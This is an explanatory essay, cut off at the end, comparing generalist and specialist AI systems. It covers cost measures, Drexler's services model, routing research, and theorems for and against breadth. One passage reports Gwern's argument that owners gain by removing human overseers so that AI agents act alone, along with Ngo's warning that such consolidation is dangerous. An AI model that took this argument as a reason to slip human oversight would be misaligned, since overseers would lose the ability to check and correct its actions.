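# Do generalist AI agents pay an efficiency tax compared with specialist systems?

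## What is being compared, and how a cost of generality is measured

A generalist AI system handles many kinds of task with one model. A specialist is a system trained or tuned for one kind of task. Researchers disagree about whether a generalist does each task worse, or for more money, than a specialist in that task. Either disadvantage is a cost of generality, or an efficiency tax.

Hospitals face this question when they choose software for their doctors. Two options are OpenEvidence, a language model trained on medical literature that suggests care and medication options, and ChatGPT for Healthcare, a hospital version of OpenAI's general chatbot. In July 2026 Sheba Medical Center in Israel became OpenAI's first international hospital partner, while Cedars-Sinai and Mount Sinai chose OpenEvidence, according to PYMNTS's *Hospitals Follow Banks' Playbook for Taming Generic AI* (2026). *What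 CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reported that by September ChatGPT for Healthcare was connected to Epic, a patient records system. OpenEvidence then offered US hospitals free systemwide deployment, according to *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026). Some doctors use both kinds of system. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) quotes Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a research center and uses OpenEvidence for drug doses and a general model for second opinions on tricky cases.

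Whether a hospital gives anything up by picking the general product depends a good deal on what one holds equal in the comparison.

### Where the line falls

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model in part as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, contrast such models with task-specific systems, which learn from labelled examples to predict one outcome, as in credit scoring. They consider a general model that is later tuned for a single job to be general-purpose still, because it relies on the broad internal representation it learned first. This classification suits regulators, who need to know what else a model could do, but it is less useful for measuring a cost of generality, because it would count many of the specialists on the market as generalists.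 The aim of the later training is what matters for performance, so a general model that a firm tunes on legal filings is a specialist.

Written guidance can make a generalist much better in one field without retraining the model. Microsoft's *Your work might not need the smartest model* (2026) describes a test in which the general model Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 76% on a software upgrade without extensions and 97% with a "migration skill", an add-on for that kind of job.

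Breadth also comes in degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts even AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to several uses. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes two ways to grade generality: by the minimum performance a system reaches across tasks, or by the number and variety of tasks it masters. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses the second method and gives the Go-playing program AlphaGo a 1 on a scale from 0 to 5.

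Breadth is different from autonomy, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines as how far a system's designers let it operate without its user's involvement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the two separately. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy, because it navigates real roads without human control, but 2 for generality, because driving is all it does. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 3 for generality, because it could translate, advise and write code, but 2 for autonomy, because it did nothing until someone typed a request, and that person had to check the result. The two are easy to confuse, which can spoil a comparison. If a broad agent works unattended for an hour while a narrow tool answers one query, the difference between their bills may have little to do with breadth.

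### How models learn

A language model is a long calculation that reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its output depends on its parameters, which are numbers (often billions of them) adjusted during training. At each step of training, a program compares the model's output with a target and computes the gradient, which describes how much a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the error. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. When one model learns two tasks, their gradients can require opposite changes to the same parameters, which is one proposed source of a cost of generality.

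Developers train models in stages. In pre-training, they feed a model enormous amounts of varied text, images or audio to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples from one domain, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones and a penalty for bad ones. Human judges can score the answers, as can automatic checks in mathematics and programming. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which passes on a skill using few resources. Developers can use any of the methods that follow pre-training to narrow or broaden a model, depending on the training material.

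A mixture of experts is a model design in which some layers consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small switching component sends each token through only a few of them. The model can therefore store a great deal while computing little for each token. Despite the name, the experts need not correspond to professions or school subjects, and the model as a whole can be as general as any other.

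### Two measures

The simplest measure is a difference in scores at an equal budget. For a task *k*:

*score gap on k = specialist's score on k − generalist's score on k*

A positive gap means that the generalist does worse than the specialist on that task, and this shortfall is the tax. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes averaging the gap over all the generalist's tasks and calls the result the Generalizability Cost. In its hypothetical example, a specialist gets 95% of airline reservations right and an agent that also handles hotels, restaurants and events gets 80% right, so the gap on flights is 15 percentage points.

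The average can hide differences between tasks. A loss of 15 points on flights and a gain of 15 on hotels cancel to zero, though an airline would care only about the loss. The formula also compares one generalist with a team of specialists, one for each task, and leaves out the cost of training them.

The other measure holds the score fixed and compares spending:

*cost ratio on k = generalist's cost to reach a given score ÷ specialist's cost to reach the same score*

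When a generalist and a specialist score equally, a ratio of generalist to specialist cost above 1 indicates a tax. Exact ties are rare, so it helps to compare cost per solved task instead. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, calculate this by dividing the price of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time costs 20 cents per solved task. The calculation assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change the chance of success on the next one, and that someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

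### Four things to hold equal

Neither measure specifies what counts as the budget. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) warns that no single indicator of efficiency is sufficient, because a model can look efficient by its parameter count but inefficient by its speed or the amount of arithmetic it performs.

A comparison at equal model size tests capacity, that is, whether a given number of parameters can hold many skills as well as it can hold one. "Size" is ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model, which may use only a fraction of its total parameters on any token.

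A stricter comparison equalises training data and compute (the amount of calculation) as well as model size, since one model may have had more training. A common estimate puts training compute at 6 × parameters × tokens, so training on the same text takes twice as much compute in a model twice as large. For this reason, *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) runs its comparisons under two protocols, one with equal tokens and one with equal compute. Researchers must also choose whether to match the total amount of data, which gives the generalist less material on task *k*, or the amount on task *k*, which means the generalist trains for longer overall.

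*The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues, 2025) compared general and specialist models matched in size and compute. It started with general base models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and trained every version on a further 58.7 billion tokens of Portuguese web text. The general versions trained once on an unfiltered sample, while the specialists trained seven times on only its legal, medical or accounting pages. On professional exams in their own field, the specialists assigned higher probability to the correct answers at every size. In law, the general model needed 1.6 times as much compute as the specialist to reach its best result at 1.5 billion parameters, and 4.3 times as much at 14 billion.

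Those ratios compare each model at its own best point, and the specialist's best was better, so the ratio would probably be even higher at equal scores. But the extra compute had some benefit, since the general models did better on Portuguese exams in other subjects. Much of this tax seems to come from training on everything else rather than from one skill damaging another.

Equal price per task is the comparison that suits buyers, who see a price but rarely see parameters or training runs. It lets a small specialist compete with a much larger generalist. In *Multimodality as Supervision* (2026), a computer vision paper, a small model trained on data from the one space where it would be used outperformed general models that were four times as expensive to run. But the method needs a new model for every new space, so its training cost grows with the number of spaces.

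A price difference between a generalist and a specialist does not by itself show that generality is the cause, because prices also differ among generalists. In one of Microsoft's upgrade tests, two generalists, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both scored 98%, but Sonnet cost $1.03 a run and Astra cost $2.49, about 2.4 times as much.

The remaining comparison is between the best available system of each kind, with no matching. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) gives a historical example, comparing BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained mainly on financial text, with GPT-4, a larger general model. The paper draws a curve for each fixed budget, along which accuracy falls as breadth grows. A bigger budget moves the developer to a higher curve, so on this account GPT-4 could be both broader and more accurate than BloombergGPT. If that is right, a tax can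 exist at every budget without affecting customers, as long as the generalists have the bigger budgets.

### An invented example

Suppose a hospital wants software to turn discharge notes into billing codes. The numbers are made up. The best specialist model on sale has 3 billion parameters, codes 80% of notes correctly and costs 2 cents a note. A general model of the same size costs the same and gets 70% right. With as much extra training as the specialist had, but on mixed material, it reaches 74%. The best general model on the market is many times larger, gets 90% right and costs 10 cents a note.

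| What is held equal | Specialist | Generalist | Is there a tax? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 80% | 70% | Yes, 10 points |
| Model size, training data and compute | 80% | 74% | Yes, 6 points |
| One solved task, by price (large generalist) | 2.5 cents | 11.1 cents | Yes, 4.4 times the cost |
| Nothing: best system of each kind | 80% | 90% | No, the generalist leads by 10 points |

Before its extra training, the small general model costs 2.9 cents per solved note, only about 14% more than the specialist. Nearly all of the 4.4-fold difference in price therefore comes from the larger model's size rather than its generality. A larger specialist might well show the same jump in price.

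The row also leaves out the cost of building the specialist. If that came to $50,000, the hospital would have to code about 580,000 notes correctly before the savings over the large model covered it, and it would have to pay again to build a specialist for the next task. A more realistic figure comes from DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), which compares a 1-billion-parameter model trained on its domain's data from the start of pre-training with a 3-billion-parameter model trained on that data only in fine-tuning. The smaller model costs more to create and less to run, and the company puts the break-even point at roughly 1 trillion tokens of use. Both models are specialists, so the comparison doesn't measure the cost of breadth, but it gives a sense of how much use a custom-built model may need before it pays for itself.

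Uncaught mistakes can matter more than either. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) multiply the cost of an error by the error rate and add the result to the price of each query. In the invented hospital, the specialist gets 20% of notes wrong and the large generalist 10%, so the generalist becomes cheaper once a wrong code costs more than 80 cents. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that a mistake in medical note-taking probably costs over $100. At $100 a mistake, the specialist would cost the hospital $20.02 a note and the large generalist $10.10.

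## The case for many narrow systems

A buyer could use many specialists instead of one generalist, with other software passing each request to the right specialist. Together, the specialists could cover all the work. Supporters of this arrangement accept that people want AI that can do almost anything, but doubt that a single model is the best way to provide it.

### General ability as a set of services

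The fullest statement of this view is Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler describes AI systems as services, each of which performs a bounded task such as translating a sentence or planning a route. When a request falls outside what the existing services can do, a development service designs, trains and tests a new one, which makes the first use slower and more expensive. Together, the services could do anything a general agent could, though no single service could. Drexler called this model comprehensive AI services (CAIS) and proposed it as an alternative to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

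Drexler borrowed the main argument for this arrangement from software engineering. Programmers build large systems out of modules, each with a defined job and a defined way for other modules to use it, so a team can test, replace or reuse one module without changing the rest. Modularity could also help an AI system learn. For example, children seldom chase balls into the road, so a self-driving car model trained only on driving might never learn to predict it. Children often chase balls in playgrounds, so a separate component that models human behaviour could learn the pattern there and then be used in the car and other products.

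Drexler also expected costs to favour narrow systems. Engineers leave out whatever a vehicle's job doesn't require, which is why a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. A developer who pays for computation has the same reason to leave route planning out of a translation system. Drexler thought training favours separate systems too, because fields such as organic chemistry and financial management depend on each other so little that different systems can learn them in parallel.

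Specialist systems can still have broad knowledge. Good translation may require some knowledge of sport, history or chemistry, and Drexler expected translation systems to acquire it. His report cites a Google model that handled 12 language pairs nearly as well as the best single-pair models, with no more parameters than one of them. Closely related tasks may therefore be able to share a model with little loss of performance.

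Other parts of the report look weaker now. Drexler asked what kind of training could teach one system to converse, steer a car and do AI research, and found it hard to imagine what generalisation on that scale would mean. Developers have since found that predicting text, followed by reinforcement learning, can produce a single model that converses, writes software and helps with research. Drexler later revised his view. The efficiency argument could still be right, because it claims only that generalists are wasteful.

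### Finite capacity

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that generalist systems are wasteful. Any learner has limited energy, memory and training time, so spreading these over more tasks leaves less for each. The group points to AlphaFold, whose developers made large gains by designing both the model and its training around protein structures. They doubt that a system that also had to learn to fold laundry could match a protein specialist. AlphaFold shows how well a specialist can do, but not how a general model with the same resources would have done.

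Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected to the related claim that human intelligence is specialised. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that all three are limited in practice.

Some companies that build specialised models make the same argument about parameters. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor, which makes programming software, compares a model to a storage drive that holds a limited number of bits. Cursor cares only about software engineering inside its own product, so Cassano wants to give that task all the space and "free up the weights [parameters] from distractions", which could let a smaller model do the job. He says that Composer, Cursor's coding model, costs about a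 tenth as much as rivals such as Anthropic's Opus.

This claim comes from a vendor, Cursor, which sells Composer. The other guest, Dmytro Dzhulgakov, works for Fireworks, which helps companies train such models. Composer 2 is also a poor test because Cursor built it from Kimi 2.5, an open general model with a trillion parameters, about 30 billion of them active at a time. Cursor then trained it further on a lot of code and some web data and world knowledge. A proper test would train two copies of one model on the same code, adding unrelated material for only one of them. Cassano also concedes that the large labs train heavily on code, so their general models are "a bit specialized as well".

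In the Portuguese experiments by Malaquias Junior and colleagues, the tax grew with model size on legal tests. This gives some reason to doubt that a shortage of space in the model is the main cause, because such a tax should shrink as models grow.

### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, a result from the 1990s. Its best-known form for learning from labelled examples is that all learning methods are equally accurate on unseen examples when averaged over every possible problem. With yes-or-no questions, for example, half of all the answer keys that agree with the training examples give a new example the answer "yes" and half give "no", so any method of guessing is right half the time on average.

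The no free lunch theorem is too sweeping to favour specialists, because their methods also average 50% over every possible problem. Nearly all of those problems are random noise, from which no method can learn anything. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that real problems are different, because real data contain patterns that a short program can describe, and different fields share many of these patterns. They took networks designed for images and fed them tables of data on subjects such as online clicks and airline delays, rearranged as pictures. The networks still learned from the tables, though the data had no spatial structure. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows mathematically that some methods do beat others on average if simpler problems count as more likely, though a computer could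 only approximate the ideal methods it describes.

So a general learning method can work well in many real fields. Whether one trained model should cover them all is a separate question, because a firm could use the same method to train a hundred specialists.

### The Average Trap

In *Position*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) try to prove that a single model is the wrong choice. They accept that real problems have structure and argue that it favours specialists.

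Their argument divides the world into K tasks, each with its own correct answers. A single model has one setting of its parameters, θ, and training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss, or error, across all the tasks. A specialist in task *k* can instead use θₖ, the best setting for that task alone. Liao and colleagues assume that the loss on task *k* rises in every direction as the parameters move away from θₖ, which makes θₖ the only best setting in its neighbourhood. They also assume that at least two tasks have different best settings. No θ can then be best for every task, and the average loss of the single model is approximately:

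L(θ) ≈ Σₖ αₖ Lₖ(θₖ) + Σₖ ½ αₖ (θ − θₖ)ᵀ Hₖ (θ − θₖ)

Here αₖ is the share of task *k* in the workload, Lₖ is the loss on that task, and Hₖ is the curvature of the loss, or how steeply it rises around θₖ. The first sum is the loss a team of specialists would have. The second is the penalty for sharing one setting, which Liao and colleagues call the Average Trap. This penalty is always above zero because each term is positive unless θ equals θₖ, and θ can't equal every θₖ at once.

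Liao and colleagues expect the penalty to grow as a model takes on more varied tasks and to shrink as tasks overlap. If tasks shared 80% of their structure, the penalty would fall to a fifth of its full size. It could never become a benefit, because they assume plentiful data for every task and compare the single model with perfectly trained specialists. Those assumptions exclude cases where practice at one task makes up for scarce data on another. Their approximation is also reliable only when the best settings for each task are close together, so it is a weak basis for predictions about very diverse tasks.

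### One parameter, then two

A simple example shows how one model can do worse than two specialists. Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, and always outputs θ. The right answer is 1 on task A and −1 on task B, so the losses are (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)². Two specialists would set θ to 1 and −1 and have zero loss. If the tasks are equally common, a single model's average loss is θ² + 1. This is lowest at θ = 0, where the loss is 1 on each task.

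The formula gives the same result. Both curvatures are 2, so each task adds ½ × ½ × 2 × 1² = ½ to the average, for a total of 1. When one task is more common, the loss is greater on the rarer one. If A makes up 90% of the work, the best compromise is θ = 0.8, with a loss of 0.04 on A and 3.24 on B.

Now suppose the model receives an input *z* that identifies the task, with *z* = 1 for task A and *z* = −1 for task B. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and outputs *a* + *bz*. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, it outputs 1 on A and −1 on B, so one model with one setting of its parameters has zero loss on both tasks.

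The penalty is gone because each task no longer has a single best setting. Task A's loss is zero whenever *a* + *b* = 1, and task B's is zero whenever *b* − *a* = 1. These two lines of best settings cross at *a* = 0, *b* = 1, where both losses are zero. Large neural networks have far more parameters, and so far more room for such crossings.

Liao and colleagues know that the losses of real networks don't have the simple shape they assume, but say that their conclusion holds as long as the tasks' gradients conflict. The example suggests that gradients can conflict during training without leaving a penalty at the end. If both parameters start at zero, task A pushes *a* up and task B pushes it down, while both push *b* up. The pushes on *a* cancel out, *b* rises to 1, and no loss remains.

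The original comparison was also uneven, since the two specialists had two parameters in total and the single model had one. When the single model also has two parameters, it ties with the team of specialists.

A real penalty returns when the model has too few parameters. Add a task C, for which *z* is 0 and the right answer is 5. The output on C is only *a*, so C requires *a* to be 5, but A and B require it to be 0. A third parameter would solve the problem. The Average Trap is therefore best read as a version of the finite-capacity argument, which applies to models that are too small for their tasks. Elsewhere in the paper, Liao and colleagues assume a model large enough to fit all its training data exactly, which is hard to reconcile with this kind of penalty.

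### Finding the right specialist

Liao and colleagues make that assumption to support another claim, that specialists need far less training data. Examples spaced a tenth of a unit apart can cover a line one unit long with about 10 points, a square with about 100 and a cube with about 1,000. Each added dimension, or independent way in which inputs can vary, multiplies the number by about 10. The paper assumes that a single model must cover the whole space of inputs, with D dimensions, while each specialist covers only a small region with at most *d* dimensions. To reach an error of ε, the single model needs examples in proportion to (1/ε)ᴰ, and the K specialists together need them in proportion to (K/ε)ᵈ. With 5 specialists, 10 dimensions overall, 2 dimensions per task and an error of 0.1, these expressions come to 10 billion for the single model and 2,500 for the specialists.

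The comparison uses information about where the tasks lie to set up the specialists, but not the single model. By Liao and colleagues' definition, all the data lie in the small regions, whichever system learns from them. A single program that answered each query by looking up the most similar training example would need examples only in those regions, and about as few as the specialists if the regions were far apart.

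The claim also depends on nearly every request reaching the right specialist. Liao and colleagues account for routing errors by multiplying the chance of choosing the wrong specialist by the harm that choice does. Both rise with the number of specialists, so they conclude that there is an ideal number, beyond which routing errors outweigh the gains. Their formula doesn't quite support this, because the term that should fall as specialists are added rises in proportion to their number. The conclusion needs a further assumption, that dividing the work more finely makes each task simpler.

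In experiments, routers have fallen well short of perfect model selection. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared 10 routing methods on more than 400,000 test instances and 33 language models. The models had complementary strengths, but several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best routers scored a few percentage points above the best single model but roughly twenty points below an oracle, a hypothetical router that knows in advance which models will answer correctly.

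Better training seems to help routers only a little. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routing methods and found that most reached similar accuracy. More data, larger text encoders and fuller fine-tuning added 1.24 points on average across eight routers. The routers learned broadly what each model was good at, but were poor at predicting which would succeed on a particular hard question before any had tried it.

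These results weaken the assumption of near-perfect routing more than they weaken the case for Drexler's services. Telling a legal question from a medical one is easier than predicting which of 33 models will answer a question correctly, and the oracle's score also includes lucky guesses. But many requests span several fields. A question about a hospital's liability for a wrong dose needs both law and medicine, so a specialist in either could miss something the other would catch.

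Routing doesn't require separate systems. A mixture-of-experts model already routes internally, and Liao and colleagues write that this design "corresponds to the routing regime" of their theory. They also cite the success of these models as evidence for their central premise. The agents they have in mind would also have separate parameters, reason in several steps, use outside tools and connect to one another in more complicated ways. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a system for both proteins and laundry might match the protein specialist if it divided the work internally.

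In the two-task example, a mixture of experts would store the answers 1 and −1 and use *z* to pick one. Like the specialists, it would have no loss and would use one stored answer per query, but it would still be a generalist. The argument for routing therefore supports dividing the work inside one model at least as well as it supports building many separate models.

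## The case for one broad agent

If a single model can divide the work internally, it can learn where to divide it during training. Supporters of one broad agent expect such a system to outperform a set of services whose boundaries people chose. Two of them, Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, made their case in reply to Drexler, though both agree with him that services will probably come first.

### Learning the whole task at once

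Engineers can build a system that answers spoken questions by making a speech recogniser, a component that interprets the words and another that finds an answer, then connecting the three. Or they can train one network to go from sound to answer, adjusting all of it according to whether the answer was right. With this second method, called end-to-end learning, the part that handles sound can learn which mistakes would make the answer wrong.

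In a 2019 summary of Drexler's report, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that the history of deep learning favours end-to-end training, which had overtaken more structured designs in computer vision and language and seemed to be doing the same in robotics. Shah expected AI services to arrive before a single general agent because structured systems need less computation, but he expected the general agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it. OpenAI's general model o3 later fit this pattern when it beat o1-ioi, a system with hand-designed strategies for programming contests.

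Most of this history concerns integration rather than breadth. A network that learns end to end to label photographs is still a specialist, as was the hand-built system it replaced. In comments under the summary, Shah predicts that integrated systems will replace modular ones at any particular task, given enough compute, data and model capacity, but that the winning systems may well specialise in bounded tasks. The case for one broad agent also requires benefits from training across many tasks, not just across the stages of one.

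Drexler answered the point about integration by treating end-to-end reinforcement learning, in his report, as a good way to make single components, which engineers can then combine. In emails that Shah published, Drexler also rejected the intuition that general agents are naturally more efficient, calling it an "illusion of simplicity". He argued that a general agent needs all the functions that the services perform, and that putting them in one opaque box only hides them. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks one agent would be simpler to build, but a weaker one to Shah, who claimed that training finds better arrangements than engineers do.

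One possible compromise is to train separate services together. A commenter on Shah's summary imagined a language service that supplies a translator, a keyboard's autocorrect and several text classifiers, and learns from the errors of all of them. Shah broadly agreed that services could train together this way, but expected the signals passing between them to become harder for people to read. The system would gain some of the benefits of end-to-end learning but lose some of the transparency that Drexler wanted from services.

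Drexler also counts agents, even general ones, as a kind of service. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that the services model still fitted reality "quite well", though language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". Counting agents as services makes the model hard to refute. If one general agent did most of the world's work more efficiently than narrow systems could, Drexler could still call it a service, but the expectation that efficiency favours narrow systems would have been wrong.

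### Work that doesn't divide neatly

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, described a dilemma for Drexler. It is harder to ensure that more powerful individual services are safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo used writing the post as an example of a task that is hard to divide among specialist services. It required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which Ngo had formed through conversations and reading and kept revising while writing. Ngo couldn't see how several services would share the work of understanding an idea, or how a service that understood it would work with another that wrote essays.

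Handing work from one system to another can also lose information. Suppose one service reads chest scans and another plans treatment. If the first must report in words that a doctor can check, such as "probable pneumonia, left lung", the second can't use any other detail that the first computed from the scan. Ngo objects to requiring that people specify or understand what each module does and how it connects to the others, though not to modules themselves. People don't know how the best cognitive structures work, Ngo argues, so a system that has to stay within human understanding will perform worse than one that learns its own structure. The loss must vary a good deal between tasks. A translation service, for example, loses little when it returns a finished page, because the page is all the user wanted.

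Ngo's other argument is about duplication. People use mostly the same mental faculties for everything they do. If many AI services also need similar faculties, it would be cheaper to build those once. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post, illustrates the saving with invented figures. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task from scratch. Alternatively, a developer could spend $999 billion on a general model and $1 billion adapting it to each task. In billions of dollars, the costs for *n* tasks are:

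*separate systems: 1,000 × n*

*shared general model: 999 + n*

For one task the two cost the same. For ten, separate systems cost $10 trillion and the shared model costs $1.009 trillion.

These savings come during development. According to the post, a general model costs more to run, so firms are likely to shrink it for a job like translation and pay for full breadth only when the work requires it, as a chief executive's job might. Sharing faculties is therefore a better argument for training one broad model than for using one everywhere. Ngo imagines a system that learns new tasks as quickly as people do, which would also save the cost of adapting it.

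It is an open question how much very different tasks can share. One test, suggested in another comment on Shah's summary, is to connect the inner layers of a network that plays a video game and one that translates Greek, then check whether training strengthens the connections. If the connections stayed weak, neither network would have much use for what the other had learned.

Even a team of narrow services may need a generalist to coordinate it. Something has to decide which services a new task requires and how to combine them, and Ngo thinks this takes a broad understanding of the world and the ability to follow a plan throughout a project. Routers that only pick a model for a single question already fall well short of perfect choices, and running a project is harder. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the coordinator out of bounded services too. The dispute would then return to whether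 coordination can be cleanly divided into separate tasks.

### Agents against tools

The essayist Gwern makes a different case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI gives people information and leaves the action to them, as Google Maps suggests a route that someone else drives, while an agent AI acts by itself. Gwern argues that agent AIs will outcompete tool AIs because they are worth more to their owners and learn better.

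The economic half rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, and the rest becomes *s* times faster, then:

*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)*

Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. Making the software 10 times faster speeds up the whole process only 1.8 times, and no improvement to the software can more than double the speed of the process. As the software improves, its owner therefore gains more by removing the person.

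People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the players mostly chose among moves the computer suggested. According to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games from around 2007, and people now mainly prepare openings.

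Drexler argues that human oversight need not slow progress much. In Shah's summary, AI services would handle decisions that need quick reactions, people would keep the important strategic ones, and basic AI research could continue without waiting for anyone's approval. Amdahl's law gives this some support, since a process in which a person accounts for 1% of the time can still run up to 100 times faster. But Ngo points out that, speed aside, a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's advice, even if the executive rarely has to decide anything. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that the resulting consolidation of narrow systems into one decision-maker would be dangerous.

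Gwern also argues that a system learns more when it can choose its own data, computation and experiments. For example, a program might have to find the point on a line where the right answer changes from "no" to "yes". To locate it to within a thousandth of the line's length, the program needs on the order of 1,000 random examples. If it can choose the examples, it needs only about 10, because each one halves the remaining interval. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no human game contained.

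Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose to only answer questions. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Gwern also concedes that agents are harder to build and can take much more computation to train.

All of this is mainly about autonomy. AlphaGo illustrates what a system gains by acting, but it can only play Go, and the trading program is just as narrow. Gwern's argument supports breadth only if an agent's work is too varied, and changes too quickly, for its owner to supply a specialist for each part.

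The essay quotes a version of this premise from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom considered it infeasible to write special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy, and expected some of the tasks to change before the software was finished. Drexler's development service is meant to remove this obstacle by building new services on request. The premise therefore depends on whether building a specialist takes longer or costs more than letting a general agent learn the job. Even if the premise holds, the agent might need breadth only for planning. Gwern lists outside software and databases among the resources an agent can learn to use, and those can be narrow.

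### The generalist advantage theorem

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, gives a mathematical version of the case for breadth. It concerns models that predict the next token of a text. The right prediction depends on the text so far and on the situation that the text describes, which Dalla Riva calls the world state. A model may treat two states alike. This does no harm if they always lead to the same next token, but otherwise the model's predictions suffer. The lowest loss that a model can reach is:

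*lowest loss = H(Y | C, W) + Δ*

Here Y is the next token, C is the context and W is the world state. H is the uncertainty that would remain even if the predictor knew the state. Δ is the excess loss from treating states alike when they require different predictions.

Suppose a legal text describes a patient who is equally likely to be 17 or 18, and the next word is "invalid" in one case and "valid" in the other. A model that ignores the patient's age can do no better than give each word a 50% chance, which adds one bit of excess loss. A billing specialist might never need to distinguish the two ages.

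Now take a mixture of T tasks in equal shares. If a model makes the same distinctions on every task, its excess loss on the mixture is the average over the tasks:

*Δ(mixture) = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T) ÷ T*

A generalist's excess loss on a mixture of tasks is the average of its excess losses on the individual tasks. None of these can be negative, so if the average is zero, each one is zero. The generalist then matches every specialist on the specialist's own task, and beats any specialist on other tasks that require a distinction the specialist doesn't make.

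The condition that a model make the same distinctions on every task is necessary, though it is missing from the theorem. Under Dalla Riva's definitions, a model counts as making a distinction across the whole mixture if it makes that distinction on any one task. A model could separate 17 from 18 in legal texts but ignore the difference in medical ones, where it also matters. It could then have zero excess loss on the mixture but not on the medical task. The condition is a substantial assumption, because much of what a generalist has to do well is carry knowledge from one field to another.

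The advantage is also narrower than its name suggests. A team of ideal specialists with a perfect router would also have no excess loss, so it would tie with the generalist. Under the theorem, the generalist beats only a specialist working outside its field. Dalla Riva's experiments with very small language models fit that part of the result. Models trained on English, French and German text predicted Italian and Finnish less well, and did worse still on the undeciphered Voynich manuscript.

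The dispute is over whether a real generalist can reach zero excess loss. Dalla Riva proves that it can't if no setting of the model's parameters makes every distinction that the mixture requires, which is the finite-capacity argument again. Adding tasks can add to the required distinctions but can't remove any. Getting close to zero on average may not be enough either. With 100 tasks, an average excess of 0.01 bits could mean a full bit of excess on one task and none on the others.

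Another result in the paper suggests how a generalist could fall behind even when it has the capacity to represent every distinction. Suppose training favours simpler models, so that a distinction survives only if it improves predictions by more than a fixed penalty. Say the distinction between 17 and 18 improves legal predictions by 0.2 bits on average and the penalty is 0.05 bits. A legal specialist would keep the distinction. A generalist with ten equally common tasks, only one of which uses it, would drop it, because the average improvement falls to 0.02 bits while the penalty stays the same. Dalla Riva uses this penalty to model a preference for simplicity, and doesn't claim that real training follows it exactly.

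The theorem also assumes that a model makes ideal use of every distinction. Dalla Riva calls any shortfall the decoding gap and leaves open how large it is in practice. Two models with no excess loss could therefore still perform differently.

Dalla Riva's theorem and the Average Trap of Liao and colleagues reach opposite conclusions because their premises are opposite. Liao and colleagues assume that no single setting of the parameters is best for every task, while Dalla Riva assumes that the generalist already has such a setting. In the earlier two-task example, the one-parameter model meets the first premise and the two-parameter model meets the second. Which premise holds for a large language model is an empirical question about the model and its training data together, as Dalla Riva writes of zero excess loss.

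## The case that narrow systems are best made from broad ones

A third view is that a model should learn from a very wide range of data and then do only one job. On this view, generalists and specialists are two stages of one process rather than competing approaches.

Drexler moved towards this view in 2023, four years after proposing AI services. By then, one general technology, the language model, could provide many different services. Developers still adapted these models to particular jobs through further training and prompts. Drexler thought this made them better, cheaper and more reliable, and summarised the idea as "Generality facilitates specialization". Drexler accepted that language models had "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut the old argument that a general agent merely hides the complexity of all its functions.

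Developers may work this way only because general models are already available to adapt. Whether they must work this way depends on how networks learn.

### Skills that build on other skills

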